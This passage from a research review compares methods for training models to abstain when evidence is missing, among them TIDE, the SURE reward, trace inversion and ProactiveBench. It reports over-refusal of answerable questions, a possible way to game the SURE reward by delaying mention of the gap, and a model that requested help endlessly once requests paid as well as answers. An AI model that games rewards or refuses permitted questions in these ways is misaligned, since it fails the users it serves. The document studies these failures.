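| Threshold alone | 83.40% | 57.95% | 29.2% to 58.0% |
| Entropy training and threshold | 86.11% | 89.22% | 88.7% to 99.4% |
| "Invalid" label | 85.44% | 97.10% | 95.2% to 99.8% |

The original model scored 87.31% on normal MNLI inputs. A confidence threshold alone works badly because the model was almost as confident on damaged inputs as on intact ones. Improving its calibration on ordinary data didn't solve this. Label smoothing and focal loss, two standard training methods, cut the expected calibration error on MNLI from 0.11 to 0.06 and 0.05, but the models changed their answers to damaged inputs hardly more often than before.

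Models trained with the "invalid" label rejected more damaged inputs than those trained with the other methods on every dataset, and lost at most 1.9 points of accuracy on normal inputs. But the label teaches them to recognise strange text, not missing evidence. "Where did the team practice for the Super Bowl?" is good English, and this training gives a model no reason to reject it for not naming the team. The label can also lead a model to reject inputs it could have used. When Gupta and colleagues trained a model only on shuffled MNLI sentences, it reached about 97% of the usual accuracy on normal ones, so the shuffled sentences still held most of the information.

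*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) supplied training questions that look normal but have no answer in the passage. Its dataset, SQuAD 2.0, adds 53,775 of these to the original SQuAD. Crowd workers had to write questions that were relevant to the passage, and the passage had to contain a plausible wrong answer to each one. One passage mentions an unnamed 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of certain whales, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the 1937 treaty, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

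The models in the study estimate the probability that the passage doesn't answer a question, and abstain when that probability exceeds a threshold chosen on separate data. This estimate is close to the support probability.

The best model scored 66.3 on a measure that gives partial credit for overlapping words and full credit for abstaining correctly. People scored 89.5, and a program that always abstained would score 48.9. On the original SQuAD, where every question has an answer, the same type of model scored 85.8.

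Rajpurkar and colleagues also trained and tested models on two kinds of automatically generated unanswerable questions, and the models scored much higher on these than on the workers' questions. The best score was 83.0 when software paired questions with other paragraphs from the same article, and 89.6 when it swapped names, numbers or other words for similar or opposite ones. The best score on the workers' questions in the same development set was 67.6. A model can reject many of the automatic questions because they are off topic or altered in a predictable way, but to reject the workers' questions it has to compare the details with the passage. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions were the plausible ones that the workers had identified.

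The workers may have left artifacts, as the writers of SNLI did. In a sample of 100 unanswerable questions, 9% depended on adding or removing a negation, such as "never". A model could learn to abstain when it sees such a word, without checking the passage. A question-only baseline would measure how well a model can identify unanswerable questions from such cues.

### Training with the wrong image

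Ahmed and colleagues designed TIDE, a two-stage training method for questions about images. They argued that ordinary training never covers what to do when the right image is missing, and the second stage adds those cases.

The first stage trains the model to match questions with images. For each question, the researchers took the right image and four wrong ones, and scored how similar the model's representation of the question was to its representation of each image. The loss is

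−log [ exp(s₀ / 0.2) / Σ exp(s_k / 0.2) ]

where s₀ is the score of the right image and the sum covers all five. If the right image scores 0.6 and the others 0.2, the fraction is 0.65 and the loss is 0.43. If all five score the same, the fraction is 0.2 and the loss is 1.61. This stage changes only the projector, which converts image features into a form the language model can use.

The second stage presents each training question four times:

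1. With its own image, where the target is the correct answer.
2. With a black image, where the target is to decline because the image is blank.
3. With a wrong image of the same kind, such as another chest X-ray, where the target is to say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about.
4. With an image from an unrelated field, where the target is the same refusal.

The 3,000 training questions therefore make 12,000 examples. This stage trains a small set of weights added to the language model.

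The researchers used the same recipe for 15 training runs on ten models and tested each on 1,000 new questions. Mirage rates on blank and wrong images ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% afterward. The true rates are probably lower in both cases, because the judge model counted more mirages than human annotators did.

The training also caused false abstention. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed, the model declined 3.5% to 25.0% of the questions that came with the right image. One run of InternVL3-8B declined 44.3% of them, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

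A general tendency to refuse could explain some of the fall in mirages. False abstention rose from 2.6% to 14.8% on average across the four Qwen runs. The original model would have reached 14.8% if it had also refused a random 12.5% of all questions. The table compares this hypothetical model with the trained one.

| | Original | Original with random refusals | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirages, blank image | 73.9% | 64.6% | 0.4% |
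| Mirages, unrelated image | 23.7% | 20.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | 37.5% | 32.8% | 24.4% |
| False abstention, right image | 2.6% | 14.8% | 14.8% |

The trained model clearly checks for blank and unrelated images. The check is much weaker for wrong images of the same kind, where random refusals would account for more than a third of the improvement. These images cause about 86% of the remaining mirages. Such cases can be hard for people to judge too. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to these images, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank ones.

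The differences between runs also seem to come mostly from how readily the model refuses. Ahmed and colleagues adjusted the probability of the word that begins a refusal. This cut one run's false abstention on the development questions from 29.2% to 10.0%, at which point its mirage rate was 10.3%. Two runs whose mirage rates had differed by 8.1 points differed by at most 2.7 points once their false abstention was equal. A developer can therefore adjust how cautious a model is after training, but lower false abstention still means more mirages.

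### Which examples made the difference

Ahmed and colleagues repeated the second stage on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples. The first three columns of figures are mirage rates on the development questions.

| Training examples | Blank | Wrong, same kind | Unrelated | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
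| Right images and wrong ones of the same kind | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| Right and unrelated images | 67.8% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

Training on blank images taught the model only to recognise blank images. The last row is the most informative because the training used the same recipe and refusal sentence but paired the refusals with unanswerable questions about the right image. The model still invented answers about blank and wrong images. Practice at refusing is therefore not enough, and the examples have to link the refusal to a problem with the image.

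Replacing the two kinds of carefully chosen wrong image with random ones from the training set barely changed the overall mirage rate (5.8%, compared with 6.1%), but accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

The first stage seems to contribute little. Used alone, it raised Qwen's mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%, and running it before the second stage gave about the same result as the second stage alone. Ahmed and colleagues support contrasting images with a theorem that a model that ignores the image can't be optimal if the image carries any information about the answer. But the theorem covers a different loss from the first stage's, one that compares how much each image raises the probability of the correct answer relative to a blank. When the researchers trained a model with that loss as a diagnostic, mirages stayed near their original level, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

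Other tests suggest that the model learned to do more than recognise its training images. On MMStar, a separate benchmark, the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. When the researchers left one of the ten subject areas out of the second stage and tested the model on it, the average mirage rate was 9.0%, close to the 8.5% after training on all ten. When they blurred the right image, the false abstention rate after second-stage training rose from 22.2% to 74.8%, as expected if the model is checking whether it can see what the question asks about.

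Instructing the original model to abstain when necessary reduced mirages to 7.0%, but false abstention was 38.0%. Having it first classify whether the image supported the question reduced mirages to 0.8%, but false abstention was 71.4%. Neither the training nor these tests included questions with no image, the case Asadi and colleagues studied.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

Reasoning models often detect that information is missing but carry on anyway. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the gap in a question. In their small study of people, participants took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones.

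They designed a reward called SURE to discourage the superfluous reasoning. The training method samples several responses to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The reward for a response is

r = 0.5 + 0.5 × acc − 0.5 × (n − k) / n

Here acc is 1 for a correct answer or a correct abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. Another language model finds that sentence.

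Suppose a model notices a missing number in its tenth sentence and eventually abstains. If it writes 40 sentences, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.63. If it stops after 12, its reward is 1 − 0.5 × 2/12 = 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying mentioning the gap until just before the end. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that the models instead wrote less and mentioned the gap at about the same point as before, or earlier.

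They trained three models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion, and compared SURE with two simpler rewards.

| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | −2 points | 1,170 |
| Accuracy minus a penalty for length | −9 points | 243 |
| SURE | −3 points | 591 |

SURE improved abstention by an average of 14.7%, but the other two rewards also improved it. All three rewarded correct abstention, and about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, so much of the gain probably comes from the abstention reward and the mix of questions, not from efficiency. SURE's advantage is that it roughly halved the reasoning on unanswerable questions while preserving accuracy better than the plain length penalty.

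The small loss on answerable questions is also evidence that the models didn't learn to refuse questions in general. Half of the test questions came from QuestBench, where the unanswerable problems are school maths problems with one piece of information removed, so a model can't tell them from complete ones by their topic. But the prompt warned models that information might be missing, which a user who forgets to state a number wouldn't do, and the training questions came from the same two collections as the test questions.

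### Working out which question the model answered

Another method leaves the model as it is and checks its reasoning afterwards. Gourabathina, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Wrong Question*, start from the idea that a model that should have abstained has often answered a different question from the one it received. Their method, trace inversion, has three steps:

1. The model answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
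2. The model receives only the reasoning and reconstructs the question it seems to answer.
3. Three automatic checks compare the reconstruction with the original. If at least two find a mismatch, the system abstains.

If a user forgets to say how far James sprints and the model assumes 60 metres, the reconstructed question will probably include the 60 metres, and comparing it with the original can expose the addition. A subtler case comes from a test of social bias, in which a grandson and grandfather are trying to book a cab and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. In the reconstruction, the question became who is "more likely" to be uncomfortable, which reveals that the model had replaced a question of fact with a stereotype.

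Gourabathina and colleagues tested trace inversion with four models on nine datasets. They counted a decision as right if the system answered when the model's answer would have been right, or abstained when it would have been wrong. Trace inversion beat five other methods in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset, and made the right decision 73% of the time on average.

The three checks have different strengths. A numerical measure of how similar the two questions are was right 84% of the time on maths and knowledge questions, where an invented detail changes the text noticeably. It did worse on the bias questions, where a change of one or two words can matter. A model trained to detect unsupported content did best on those. The vote was better overall than any single check.

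Trace inversion tests for a particular mismatch, so it is closer to a check on the evidence than to a habit of refusing. But it only checks whether the model kept to the question. A model that understands the question but makes an arithmetic mistake may pass, and so might one that invents the contents of a missing X-ray. If the user asks what the X-ray shows and the model describes an opacity, the reconstructed question will also be about what the X-ray shows, so the two will match. The method also depends on the model writing down its assumptions.

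### When asking for help pays too well

A model that lacks evidence can sometimes ask for it, but training can make it ask too often. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on images too unclear to identify, such as an object behind blocks or the first stroke of a sketch. The model could name the object, abstain, or ask for something that would help, such as moving the blocks. After a useful request, it received a clearer image and could choose again. The models averaged 79.8% accuracy when they were given the clear image from the start, and more than 60 percentage points less when they had to ask for it.

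De Min and colleagues then trained two models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, and a fixed amount r for a useful request. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average and asking earns r, so it should ask whenever p is below r. At r = 0.5, it should ask when it is less than 50% confident. At r = 1, asking is always at least as good as answering, even when the image is clear.

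The effect on Qwen2.5-VL-3B was large. The table shows its results on ChangeIt, a set of instructional videos it wasn't trained on. During the test, the model can request other frames from the video.

| Reward for a useful request | Accuracy | Requests per question |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 55.6% | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.4% | 18.6 |

With equal rewards, the model asked constantly and rarely answered. The training also consisted of single turns, so each request earned its reward immediately and the model never encountered the consequences of asking repeatedly. In the test, it eventually ran out of requests and failed.

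Equal rewards don't always have this effect. LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, the other model, averaged 40.7% across all seven tasks with r = 1, up from 4.5% before training, and made 3.7 requests per question. The reward makes constant asking a good strategy, but a model may not learn it in a particular training run.

In an online discussion of *ProactiveBench*, the researchers said they had also tried scaling the rewards by the model's confidence and by how much that confidence rose after a request, which generally improved results. Rewarding a rise in confidence is a sensible way to encourage useful requests, provided the confidence tracks the evidence. The model that became more confident when its question was cut to "did" would have earned this reward even though it had less information.

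De Min and colleagues also tested whether models ask out of habit or because they understand what is missing. They replaced the useful requests with senseless ones from other tasks, such as asking to rewind the video when the image is a sketch. Among models without the special training, LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-8B, which already seldom asked, made 86% and 90% fewer requests. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B, which asked often, chose a senseless request 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones. It was mostly asking to avoid the option to abstain, rather than using good judgement.

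The same test would be valuable for the trained models. They learned from sketches and cropped photographs, where every request among the options was useful, so they could have earned their rewards by picking any option worded as a request.
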